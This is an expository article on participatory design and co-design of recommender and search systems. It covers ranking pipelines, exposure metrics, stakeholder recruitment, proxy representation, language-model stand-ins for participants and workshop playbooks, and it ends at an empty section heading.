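# Participatory design and co-design of recommender and search systems

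## How recommenders are built, and what participatory design would change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a query. The items might be posts in a social feed, songs on a streaming service, or loans that a small lender could fund. An information retrieval system, such as a search engine, finds and orders items in answer to a query. Both affect what people come across and whose work finds an audience. In participatory design, the people affected by a system share the decisions about what to build, with an explicit concern for who holds power. Co-design means joint work by designers and stakeholders, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

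A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) points out that the recommender on the microlending site Kiva influences which loans each lender sees, and therefore which borrowers receive money. Borrowers are stakeholders even if they never see a recommendation. Researchers call them providers, meaning people or organisations whose items the system recommends or retrieves, such as artists on a music service or sellers in an online shop. Understanding what providers could help decide requires knowing where in the system decisions are made.

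### From candidates to a ranked list

Large recommenders usually work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training methods for these systems, describes three standard ones. Candidate generation first cuts a catalogue of possibly billions of items to a small subset. A ranking model then scores that subset, typically to increase clicks or viewing time. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order for other business aims, which the paper says include diversity, fairness and revenue.

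LinkedIn's feed is a useful current example because its engineers have described it in detail. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains how the feed orders posts for 1.2 billion members. For each request, the system gathers candidate posts from several sources, and typically about 500 of them reach the ranking model. The model takes in up to 1,000 posts that the member saw recently and what they did with each one. It then predicts how likely the member is to take certain actions on each candidate, such as a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) or a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). An objective function combines these predictions into one number per post, using a weight for each action. (In general, the objective function is the quantity that engineers train or tune a ranking model to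 maximise.) The system sorts the posts by that number and applies some final business rules.

The social network X (2026) publishes code for its "For You" feed, where the combination is a plain weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

X's model predicts fifteen actions. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which push a post down.

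Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, post A has a 0.30 chance of a long dwell and a 0.02 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.20 chance of a long dwell and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If a long dwell counts 1 and a comment counts 2, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.30, so A comes first. If a comment counts 5 instead, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.45, so B comes first. Engineers can check predictions against what people went on to do. They can also tune weights by experiment, but only toward a goal that a person has already picked. Participatory design would open choices like this to more people.

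After the member has scrolled, the record of what appeared and what the member did becomes new training data, which LinkedIn uses to update its ranking models daily. Very active members supply most of each day's data, although Hertel and colleagues have so far seen no sign that this makes the ranking worse for everyone else. Clicks are also an ambiguous signal. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey of both search and recommendation, that a click may well indicate usefulness in web search but means less in news, where readers can get what they came for from the headline alone.

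Search uses much of the same machinery, but someone who types a query states a need, at least roughly. The system can compare the words of the query with those of the documents, and a hired outside assessor can often judge whether a result fits. A recommender usually has to infer the need from past behaviour, the time of day or the page where the person arrived. One family of methods, collaborative filtering, uses patterns in who consumed what and ignores the content of items. Outside assessors are less helpful for recommenders, since whether a song suits somebody depends on that person's taste. The distinction is blurry, though, because many search engines also personalise results. A programmer and a herpetologist who both search for "python" probably want different things.

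### What a position is worth

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so an item's place matters as well as its presence. Researchers put a number on this with a position discount, a weight that shrinks on the way down the list. A common choice is logarithmic:

$$d(\text{rank}) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + \text{rank})}$$

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.431 |

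The score of a whole list is the sum of each item's usefulness multiplied by the discount at its position. The same discounts can represent exposure, the share of attention that an item or provider can expect from its positions in ranked lists. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a more general version that replaces the logarithm with the fraction of users who examine each position. An item's exposure is then the average of these fractions over the positions where the system might put it.

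A small difference in score can lead to a large difference in exposure. Suppose a recruiter's search tool rates two job candidates at 0.80 and 0.79. If it always sorts by score, the first candidate gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.631, which is 37% less. If it alternates which candidate comes first from one search to the next, each averages about 0.82.

The logarithm is a convention, and measurements on the actual system would be better. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions getting them directly through eye-tracking or indirectly through experiments that swap items between positions. Other standard formulas make different guesses about how people read. One counts the top few positions equally and ignores everything below them, and another assumes that attention drops by a constant factor with each position.

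### Users as evaluators of other people's designs

*Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual development cycle. Designers first identify an opportunity, perhaps from their own experience, a user study, a contract or a regulation. They then test the idea offline, using stored data to check whether the new model would have predicted people's past behaviour better than the old one. Some teams then show a prototype to a small group of users. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, and compares clicks, time spent or purchases. Designers use the results in the next round.

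LinkedIn's account shows why the live test matters so much. Its engineers tried a ranker built on a large language model. It looked promising offline but never beat the existing system with real members, partly because a text prompt was a poor way to convey how closely two people are connected. With the winning design, members spent 2.10% more time on the feed and liked, commented and reshared 3.52% more often.

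Members influenced that outcome, since the test ran on their behaviour, but only through the quantities the company had chosen to count. Somebody who stayed longer and regretted it afterwards counts as a gain. Averages can also mislead about who is satisfied. Ekstrand and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that if a service serves a smaller group badly and those users leave, its average satisfaction can rise as a result.

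Ekstrand and colleagues object to this pattern in their 2025 paper. Users take part by evaluating other people's designs, often without knowing it, and the designers decide what kind of response users can give. Providers, whose income may depend on the result, tend to be even less involved.

### From the shop floor to four levels of participation

Participatory design grew out of a similar complaint about workplaces. In 1970s Scandinavia, trade unions wanted a say over the computers arriving in their members' jobs. *Participatory Design* (Wacnik, Daly and Verma, 2024) describes one early project, in which representatives of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union investigated new workplace technology with government researchers. The project led to proposals for computer-based planning systems, changes to the organisation of shop-floor work, and a textbook that taught union members about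 planning, control and data processing. Workers cannot bargain over a technical argument they do not follow, and ranking metrics pose the same difficulty for people who take part in designing recommenders.

The term has since come to be used more loosely. Of the 88 design articles that Wacnik and colleagues reviewed, 65 described participation at several stages of a project, but a few described involving people only midway, for instance to try out prototypes. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much influence participants had. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish four levels of participation, which the examples below apply to a music service.

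| Level | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give opinions when designers ask | A focus group of artists tells the team which recommendations frustrate them |
| Involvement | Contribute to particular decisions inside a frame that designers have set | In a workshop, artists comment on three ready-made rules for mixing old hits with new releases |
| Participation | Guide the design and help set its agenda | Artists name the neglect of new releases as the problem to solve, and write the ranking criteria together with engineers |
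| Co-production | Hold an equal say in goals and outcomes | A collective of artists starts a recommender for its own members' work and decides jointly with the developers whether to launch it |

On this scale, co-design typically reaches the level of participation, while participatory design in the full sense aims for co-production. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, where they say that co-design usually focuses on a particular product and lacks the explicit politics of participatory design.

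Most AI projects stay at the lower levels, and critics have called their participation token. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory. All 80 projects involved stakeholders in shaping the user interface, but only 8 let them give input on the model and its features, the objective function or the decision thresholds. Recommenders differ from many kinds of software in that much of what matters to people lies outside the interface, in the candidates, the predictions and the weights, which participants seldom get to influence.

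### Control over a feed and power over its design

Users already have some control over their feeds. X's system removes posts that contain muted keywords or come from muted or blocked accounts before it scores the rest. It also predicts whether a user would mark a post "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* comments on code released when X was still called Twitter. It welcomes the high weight on negative feedback, because people could improve their own feeds with a little effort, but says more explicit controls would be much better.

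Ekstrand and colleagues use two terms from research on user empowerment to describe what is missing. "Power to" is a person's capacity to act within a given setting. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what one wants, and it limits what anyone with "power to" can do. A user of X can mute a word but has no say in how heavily a predicted block counts against a post, and platforms adjust such weights frequently, as the Knight commentary notes. Providers have less of both kinds of power, since a musician, for example, can do little to change the function that ranks the songs.

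Publishing the formula does not transfer power either. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubted that a partial release of the code would even bring clarity, because the role of X's AI model Grok in prioritising posts remained uncertain. Participatory design aims to share design authority, which is the power to decide what a system optimises, how to judge it and whether to release it.

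### Participation at every stage

Ekstrand and colleagues propose to share that authority in problem definition, design, evaluation and monitoring.

Problem definition starts from what people need, without assuming that they need a recommender. On a music service, listeners may want to hear when a favourite artist releases something. Artists may want the system to recommend their newer songs when it favours their old hits, and the operator has to earn enough to keep the service running. Designers would draft a list of the groups with a stake, and early participants would then name the people missing from it.

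In the design stage, participants would help decide where recommendations appear, which items qualify and which take priority, what data the system may use, and how users and providers can opt out. They would also work on the objective function. Engineers would stay actively involved because they know what is technically possible and how a proposal would affect the rest of the system, but they would no longer have the final say. Language models may ease some of the work of translating people's words into ranking behaviour. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tests whether a language model that reorders a list will respond to a social objective written in its prompt. Workshop participants could draft such a prompt without any mathematics, but someone would still have to check what the model does with it over thousands of lists.

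Under the proposal, participants would help define the evaluation metrics, choose the test data, decide what counts as success in an A/B test, and interpret the findings, rather than only saying whether they like the results. After launch, they would decide what the platform must keep measuring, review how the system behaves, and propose changes or removals based on their own experience and what they hear from others.

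The main reason for participatory design is that a design team working alone builds in its own values and its best guess at everyone else's. According to the paper, this problem is most serious in recommenders for social good, such as those meant to save energy or widen access to credit, because people disagree about what "good" means there, and a well-meaning team can impose its definition on a community that does not share it. A more practical reason is that insiders know things that designers don't. Teachers looking for nonfiction to use in class told researchers that ordinary search engines often led them to paywalled texts, and that they wanted to filter for readability and match texts to pupils' interests. The paper also hypothesizes that people will trust a recommender more if they or their communities had a real say in making it.

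The paper's claims about better and more trusted systems need data, unlike its argument about values, and its evidence is thin. Its worked cases rely heavily on interviews, which by its own scale are closer to consultation than to shared power. One study of fairness at Kiva, for example, interviewed the organisation's employees but not the people who lend through the site. The paper acknowledges this, calling its discussion forward-looking and saying that much of the work of adapting these methods "has yet to be done". Even experienced designers find metrics hard to interpret, so letting outsiders judge them will probably take new protocols and tools, and the paper calls for tools that researchers have validated across several applications. It expects participatory recommendation to begin with small systems for well-defined uses. It also acknowledges a tension that better tools would not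 resolve, since commercial platforms mostly want sales, engagement and revenue, and sharing power may reduce all three.

### Why ranking is a hard case for co-design

Much participatory AI work deals with systems that classify or score people one at a time. A bank's lending model, for example, can approve two good applicants without disadvantaging either, and its decision should not depend on which loan officer handles the application. The 2022 survey by Ekstrand and colleagues uses lending to show that much of this does not hold for ranking.

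Positions in a ranking are rival goods, so one provider can gain visibility only if another loses it, even on X, where the model scores each post independently of the other candidates. Suppose artists in a workshop agree that a newcomer should move from fourth place to first. With the logarithmic discount, the newcomer gains 0.569 in exposure. The three artists above each slip one place and lose 0.369, 0.131 and 0.069, which also adds up to 0.569. Diversity rules add to the competition, because once one article on a story has taken the top slot, a second good article on the same story may lose its place to a different topic. Besides users and providers, the groups with an interest in the ranking include the people a news item is about and, on a food delivery platform, the drivers whose work depends on which restaurants the system recommends. A workshop that gathers only one of these groups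 may reach agreement easily because the people who would lose out are absent.

Everyone sees a different list, so participants have no single ranking to discuss together. A result that looks absurd to one of them may be exactly right for the account it came from. Personalisation does have an advantage, because the system ranks items repeatedly, whereas a loan decision is made once. A song that loses the top position today can have it tomorrow for another listener, so exposure can even out over many requests.

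Many effects of a recommender show only in aggregate. Nobody can tell from one person's recommendations whether two groups of providers get comparable exposure. A satisfied user may never learn that the system showed somebody else better job adverts. LinkedIn's 2.10% gain in time spent is too small for any member to notice. The gain was 2.38% among members who visit daily and 0.82% among those who visit monthly, and there was no statistically significant change among new members. Participants who want to judge such effects depend on statistics that the company computes from data it holds. Ekstrand and colleagues count access to data and computing among the sources of power that designers may have and other participants lack.

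The system also keeps changing. New items and users arrive, engineers adjust the weights, and a model that learns from yesterday's clicks can order the same posts differently today without anyone deciding that it should. A group that examines and approves a recommender in March might by summer be using a ranking that none of its members has reviewed.

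## Who takes part, and who speaks for those who do not

Somebody has to decide who belongs in a group before it can review a ranking. Ekstrand and colleagues list users, providers, subjects (the people an item is about), the organisation that runs the platform, and its developers. Non-users also belong on the list.

Take an invented case, in which a city library plans a streaming service for local music and wants it to recommend songs.

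| Group | Who they are here | What they could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Listeners with an account | Music they like, found with little effort |
| Providers | Musicians in the catalogue | An audience, bookings, income |
| Subjects | People whom songs are about, or a community whose traditional songs others record | Their privacy, and how others see them |
| Non-users | Musicians who have uploaded nothing, venue owners, taxpayers | Trade that follows the recommendations, public money |
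| Staff | Librarians who check uploads, engineers | Workload, jobs |
| Platform | The library and its funders | Budget, reputation |

If only users take part, the musicians whose work is recommended are left out. Suppose a music catalogue holds 400 acts, and the system recommends only the 60 with at least 500 plays because its predictions for them are more reliable. A panel of listeners hears songs by those 60 and may be delighted. The other 340 get no exposure from recommendations, so they gain few plays and stay below the threshold. Listeners couldn't see this from their own recommendations, but a musician with 40 plays would probably ask about it at the first meeting.

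The groups in the map's rows are still too broad for ranking. Established musicians and newcomers are both providers, but they compete for the same positions in the ranking, so one musician can't speak for both. A map for a recommender has to split a group wherever some members would gain at the expense of others.

### Whether anyone wants a recommender

People on the map should be able to say early on that they don't want a recommender. If they are invited to "help design our recommender", the decision to build one has already been made. In the library's case, listeners might only need notifications about new releases, which don't require a ranking model. Musicians might prefer a concert calendar, or a weekly playlist that a librarian picks.

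Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, also want broad participation when a project decides whether its problem needs a technical solution at all. Researchers have reasons to skip that question. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, interviewed five people who run participatory AI projects, and several felt career pressure to produce a technical contribution. One described a nonprofit centre that chose not to use the finished algorithm day to day but benefited from administrative work done along the way. Three of the five said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use. Some fell out of use when researchers changed universities or a partner changed how it collected data, so disuse doesn't show that nobody wanted them. These accounts suggest that a working system is a poor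 measure of how much the partner benefited.

### How participatory AI projects recruit

Kim and colleagues conducted interviews, but the larger part of their study was a collection of 37 AI projects with some form of participation. For each project, they recorded who was recruited, by whom and how. The last column below roughly matches their categories to the library example.

| Role | Projects (of 37) | Rough equivalent |
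|---|---|---|
| People who use the system | 24 | Listeners |
| People who create or label data | 23 | Volunteers who tag songs |
| Collaborators | 17 | A musicians' association |
| People whom the system's decisions concern | 14 | Musicians it ranks |
| Clients | 9 | The library |
| Regulators and governing bodies | 6 | The city council |

Projects could recruit more than one group, so the numbers overlap. Fewer than half recruited the people the decisions were about, who in a recommender would include most providers. A team that copied common practice could easily recruit only users.

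Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in 5. Recruitment was most often through organisations (22 projects), followed by media and online platforms (17), personal networks (10) and events (6). Some teams used radio, loudspeaker announcements or posters, and recruitment places included bicycle shops and bus stops. Only 17 project teams documented how they recruited every group.

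The team assembled this collection for variety, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. One project concerned social media, and the list of domains has no entry for music, news or shopping. Projects that failed to recruit anyone probably never produced a paper to include.

The interviews help to explain the pattern. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls had mixed results, and one interviewee knew of a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits and got no collaborations. But relying on networks narrows the range of views. An interviewee at a nonprofit kept making cold calls because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Another regretted leaving out a whole group. Including it could have added years of legal and logistical work, but the interviewee thought even a small, biased sample would have been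 better than none.

Kim and colleagues advise building relationships before a project needs them, such as by volunteering with community groups or helping to organise local workshops. A senior researcher can maintain long partnerships that junior colleagues then draw on. Kim and colleagues also want teams to record which contacts led to a partnership, where the money came from, and who refused or never answered. Teams can learn from refusals which communities are missing and why. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from researchers Kim and colleagues already knew, and no community group gave its own account of these relationships. The study also did not test whether better relationships produce better systems.

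Recruiting is easier in some ways for a commercial music platform. It can message every musician in its catalogue, so it could choose participants at random from acts with few plays, which isn't possible when recruiting through personal networks. It would still miss musicians who never joined or who have left.

### Pay, time and repeated requests

Participation takes money and time from both sides. One interviewee found this work harder to fund than defence and security projects. The interviewee at the nonprofit pointed out that projects need to pay the partner organisation as well as the participants, because its staff do the coordinating. Another said there is little funding for maintaining systems afterwards.

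That last gap matters more for recommenders than for a one-off design, since somebody has to keep reviewing the ranking. At an assumed $30 an hour, twelve people who meet for three hours a month cost $12,960 a year, before anyone pays an organiser or an interpreter. Unpaid panels are cheaper, but they favour people who can afford to give their time away. Timing also filters people, as an evening meeting suits office workers and excludes musicians with a concert to play. Several projects in the collection offered online participation and flexible hours for this reason. (Getting people into the room does not guarantee that anyone listens to them there.)

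Organisations that are easy to find probably receive the most requests. Kim and colleagues cite a community guide, *Why Am I Always Being Researched?*, which recommends compensation and working with community leaders. Their nonprofit interviewee argued that researchers should check whether a group has the capacity to take part, and noted that a university's past conduct affects how people receive the next request. Groups that do not reply may therefore distrust researchers as well as have too many requests to answer. Community groups have also told researchers that they object to teams that collect their data and leave.

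### The decision sieve

Even willing participants can't attend every meeting, so a project has to choose who joins which decision. Jauhar and colleagues, who work at an Indian legal think tank and a research centre at IIT Madras, propose a two-step "decision sieve" for making that choice.

The project first identifies its stakeholders by four attributes taken from earlier research. Power is the ability to impose one's will on others. Legitimacy is influence that seems justifiable even to those it affects. Urgency is how quickly a claim needs an answer, and harm is how badly the project could damage someone's interests. In that research, anyone with two or more of these attributes counts as an important stakeholder.

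The project then chooses whom to involve in each decision. It considers urgency first, because a late answer may be useless, then legitimacy, which at this step mostly means expertise, and finally power. It no longer considers harm. By default, many people take part at the start and the end, and experts handle the technical middle. This hourglass shape comes from research on writing constitutions. Jauhar and colleagues reason that training non-specialists for the middle stage may cost more than their input is worth.

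Suppose the library has to decide how much past plays should count in the ranking score.

| | Urgency | Legitimacy | Power | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Low | High (expertise) | Some | Low |
| Label with a third of the songs | High (its contract ends next month) | Some | High | Low |
| Musician with 40 plays | Low (the loss is gradual) | Low (no technical expertise) | None | High |

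The musician has only one attribute, so she might fail the first step. If someone lets her through, she still ranks last at the second, where harm no longer counts. The record label ranks first because of a deadline it may have set itself. The musician would be excluded from setting the score's weights anyway, because they belong to the technical middle of the hourglass, which Delgado and colleagues found participants rarely reach.

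Jauhar and colleagues anticipate some of this. They deliberately put power last, admit that powerful stakeholders will probably get their way regardless, and describe the scheme as guidance that a project can set aside. An urgent objection from a non-expert can override the hourglass. They also rate vulnerable people highly in their examples, counting prisoners awaiting trial as both urgent and exposed to harm. A sympathetic project manager could likewise decide that the musician's claim is urgent and legitimate. But the musician's place would then depend on the manager's judgment, and Jauhar and colleagues concede that these classifications are subjective.

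The sieve can therefore exclude the weakest people, especially when harm is slow and each person bears only a little of it, as is usual in ranking. The second step would be safer if it kept harm as a criterion and put it first, and if people could challenge how the project has classified them. The technical middle could also be smaller than the hourglass implies. Choosing a type of model takes specialists, but deciding how to weigh popularity against novelty is mostly a judgment about who deserves attention.

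### When organisations speak for people

Many projects use proxy participants, who take part on behalf of a group without belonging to it. For example, Kiva's staff have spoken for its borrowers, and food-bank clients were absent from a project on distributing food donations. Jauhar and colleagues suggest that civil society groups could represent prisoners awaiting trial, and think that officials and politicians may be legitimate proxies for marginalised groups.

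A good proxy can do things that individuals often can't. A caseworker sees hundreds of cases and may notice a pattern that no single client would. An organisation can attend for years, bargain with a company, and protect members who fear the consequences of complaining. Consulting a proxy also spares people repeated requests. The researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed valued partners who already had a community's trust, which would have taken the researchers years to earn.

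Representation by proxy also has drawbacks. A proxy hears from some people more than others. A musicians' association made up mostly of established acts, for example, could sincerely ask for rules that keep newcomers out. Organisations also have their own agendas, as one interviewee said of nonprofits, and those that depend on the platform for money may soften their criticism. Disagreements within a group tend to get lost when a proxy speaks for it. Once the proxy has agreed to something, the people it represents may lose the chance to refuse.

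*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from political theory, in which representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them. By that standard, an association that takes each draft rule back to its members, including those whose work is not played, is a better proxy than an official who relies on general knowledge. A project could reasonably ask a proxy how it learns what the people it represents want, when it last asked them, and how they could replace it.

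### Language models as stand-ins

In the last few years, language models have come into use as a cheaper substitute for human participants. Someone gives a model a description of a person and asks it to answer as that person would. Researchers call the results silicon participants or synthetic users. According to *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), one company has advertised user research "without the users".

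Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to use language models in place of human participants, 13 of them papers or reports and 3 commercial products. Fourteen cited speed and scale as potential benefits, eight cited lower costs, eight cited more diverse data, and six cited sparing people from harmful tasks. One estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than an online labour platform. These are real advantages, because a small team can't afford hundreds of interviews and a model can respond at any hour in many languages.

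Some objections to simulated participants are practical. Models make things up, reflect attitudes from the time of their training, represent minority views poorly, and can't supply evidence such as reaction times. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may fix all of this. Their deeper objection is that simulation moves power to the developers, because simulated participants can't withhold data, walk out, or report a project to a journalist as real people can. Researchers also lose the understanding that comes from meeting people whose position they can imagine being in. Agnew and colleagues add that if some people would rather not take part, researchers should find that out by asking them.

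Researchers have since tested the practical objections seriously. The best-known favourable result comes from a study that simulated over 1,000 people using two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to a large US social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the study's data are not public, and ran a broader test. They built "digital twins" from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

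| How the model was prompted | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the scale. The personal data barely improved accuracy. It helped the model tell people apart, though the correlation is still weak. The twins' answers varied less than real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education.

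Group averages were better, but the twins' average was still off by 0.352 standard deviations, which is a squared error of about 0.12. The average of $n$ randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of $1/n$ in the same units, so the twins did roughly as well as a random sample of eight to ten people. Workshops are about that size, although their members are seldom a random sample. For each twin, a real person had also spent nearly two and a half hours answering questionnaires.

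Some of the errors directly concern recommenders. Compared with their human counterparts, twins rated online targeting as less intrusive, were more accepting of hiring algorithms, and were more likely to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations. A team that consulted the twins might conclude that people mind tracking less, and manage their feeds more strategically, than they actually do.

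Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on a US survey and on a survey of values in 63 countries. They compared each model with a simple lookup table that returns the usual answer for people of the same demographics. No model beat the table at predicting individuals' answers, and on the values survey all four were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. The models matched overall distributions fairly well when asked for percentages, but they exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The models also misidentified the group that held a view most strongly in at least half of cases.

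These problems persisted with bigger models in Chen and colleagues' test, and Peng and colleagues got no better results overall from newer models than from GPT-4.1. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reviews research that found the answers also depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

None of these tests asked people to judge rankings, but the errors they found would matter for that task too. Participatory design needs the disagreements within a group and the views of its less typical members, and the models reproduce these worst. A simulated newcomer on the library's panel would probably repeat what people generally say about newcomers.

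Models may still help with preparation, such as finding confusing instructions before a workshop or suggesting groups that have been left out. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025), a study of designers talking with simulated users, warns that these users lack lived experience and that designers need to check what they learn from them. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing any simulation with real people's answers and a simple baseline before relying on it, which still requires recruiting some participants.

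## Playbooks and workshops, and how to adapt them to ranking

Once the library has gathered its listeners, musicians and staff, it can use a playbook, which is a reusable set of activities, templates and instructions for running a participatory process. Ekstrand and colleagues expect two participatory AI playbooks to be useful for recommenders, although neither was written with ranked lists in mind. One helps teams document datasets, and the other helps young people imagine better schools.

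### Documenting data, reimagining a classroom

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of work with 12 teams at a large technology company to produce 22 structured summaries of machine learning datasets. A data card consists of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer. The template covers 31 themes, such as who funded the dataset, how people labelled it and what its known biases are. Teams break each theme into questions at three levels of detail, named after optical instruments. The last column below applies these levels to the library's record of who played what.

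| Level | Example from the paper | Version for the library's play log |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope (overview) | Does the dataset contain sensitive human attributes? | Does the log record songs that the system showed and nobody played? |
| Periscope (specifics) | Did the team collect each attribute intentionally? | What share of acts have fewer than 500 plays? |
| Microscope (reasons) | Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use? | Why did the library set its threshold at 500 plays, and who might lose by it? |

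A team can also ask who, what, when, where, why and how about one topic, such as consent, at every stage of a dataset's life. Reviewers then grade the finished card from "poor" to "outstanding" on five dimensions, including accountability and risk. They give evidence for each grade and suggest a next step. Pushkarna and colleagues introduced the grades because earlier reviewers' comments had been too speculative to act on.

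This work led to the Data Cards Playbook. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Power to the People?* as an introductory part called Essentials and two modules, with downloadable templates. The activities range from identifying stakeholders and the card's likely readers to evaluating a draft. Pushkarna and colleagues tried their workshop method in several fields, including healthcare and geospatial data. This is weak evidence that the method would transfer to ranking.

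The people who filled in the cards were mostly engineers, scientists and analysts. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend the cards only for readers who have access to technical expertise, and say that a product's users need other kinds of explanation. Most listeners and musicians are therefore not among the intended readers.

Chang and Dudy (2022), in *Expansive Participatory AI*, worked with high-school students. They worry that co-design in an unequal institution will take the institution's habits for granted, and they offer four principles for avoiding this:

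- Treat the institution's practices as things people made and can change, for instance by imagining them in an everyday or fantastical setting.
- Treat AI as a means to a better institution.
- Leave technical feasibility for later.
- Accept that participants will contradict themselves while they work out what they want.

In their workshop, students visited a cooperative house where 70 students lived, then used junk to build ideal places for working together. They considered what technology might add, and finally how to bring their ideas back into a classroom. They came up with a technology that would make their dreams visible as they spoke, but feared that school had no room for dreaming because its goal was work. With the facilitators' encouragement, they redesigned the classroom for both work and dreaming. The short paper gives no timings or number of participants, so another team could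 borrow its principles but would have to design the sessions itself.

Data Cards cover what goes into a system, and Chang and Dudy's principles help people rethink its purpose. Neither has an activity for deciding which songs qualify, what the objective function should reward, or who moves down when somebody else moves up.

### Can good documentation serve a harmful system?

Birhane and colleagues object that the Data Cards Playbook gives participants fixed roles and narrow tasks, with hardly any room to negotiate what the AI system is for. A team could follow every instruction and produce an excellent dataset for a computer vision system that targets refugees, and better performance would not make that system less harmful.

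Birhane and colleagues grant that such exercises encourage people to examine what they are making, which partly answers their criticism. *Data Cards* includes a case study of a team that had labelled 100,000 regions of images with the apparent gender and age range of the people in them. The team's card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The company's internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, and began asking when labellers were supposed to choose "unknown". The rate turned out to be fairly typical for such data, but without the card the question might not have come up. Cards can also list unacceptable uses, which gives critics a written commitment to point to.

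Still, that team started its card after the dataset was complete, and a card gives outsiders no power to stop anything. The objection seems right if documentation is all a team does. At the library, a careful card for the play log would improve the recommendations even if the musicians had wanted a concert calendar instead of recommendations.

One remedy is to discuss the purpose first. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes workshops on AI in hiring that introduced a "Question Zero", whether the situation calls for an AI system at all. Participants then worked on an invented hiring tool and wrote proposals in the form "A [person] should [action]". The library could borrow both ideas if a "no" to Question Zero can end the project.

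### Six questions to settle beforehand

*Participatory Design of AI Systems* (Zytko, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2022) lists six questions for a conference panel: who runs the research, which aspects of the AI are open to co-design, how participation happens, what researchers do with the things participants make, how people with different expertise can work together, and which difficulties persist. The paper doesn't answer them, but they make a good checklist for adapting a playbook.

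A ranking workshop needs an engineer who can run the ranker on request and explain why a song landed where it did. It would also benefit from a facilitator who is not on the library's staff, possibly a past participant. Ten people had registered for one of Munarini's sessions, but only one was there at the start. She couldn't send reminders because she had collected no contact details, to protect privacy. Three more people arrived over the next forty minutes, so she replaced the planned small groups with a single conversation. One participant later volunteered to co-facilitate the next session, which Munarini sees as a shift of authority towards people with lived experience. The shift is small, since it concerns one volunteer and a fictional system, and running a session is not the same as deciding what a company builds. But the idea is easy to copy. A musician who has sat on one panel could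 probably explain exposure to the next in words that other musicians use.

**What is open.** Zytko and colleagues note that the data, the model or the intended use may already be fixed. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) warn in their review of justice-oriented work, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, that designers have often made the real decisions before participants arrive. The library should therefore give participants one list of what is open to change and another of what is fixed. The open list might include which songs qualify, how much past plays count, and whether listeners can turn recommendations off. The fixed list might include the budget and the type of model. Participants should be able to challenge the fixed list, because some items on it may only be inconvenient to change.

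Zytko and colleagues criticise researchers who hold one workshop or focus group about a design they have already made and call it participatory design. A single session is especially weak for ranking, because an engineer needs time to turn a suggestion into a rule and run it for many users. Participants have to come back to see the effect of their suggestions.

**What happens to the results.** When someone reorders a list by hand, several different rules could explain the new order, so participants should see which rule the engineer inferred and be able to reject it. Zytko and colleagues ask who owns what participants make. Birhane and colleagues describe a strong answer from New Zealand, where the Māori community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, then kept companies from obtaining the data. Musicians who tag songs for the library could likewise set terms for any other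 use of the tags.

People who know little about AI may keep an idea to themselves for fear of looking foolish, particularly if someone else in the group uses technical terms. The engineer can say "which songs the system considers" instead of "candidate generation", and "what counts as a good list" instead of "objective function". The engineer should get used to these phrases before the session.

The remaining question, about persistent difficulties, needs a longer answer.

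### How workshops can fail the people they are for

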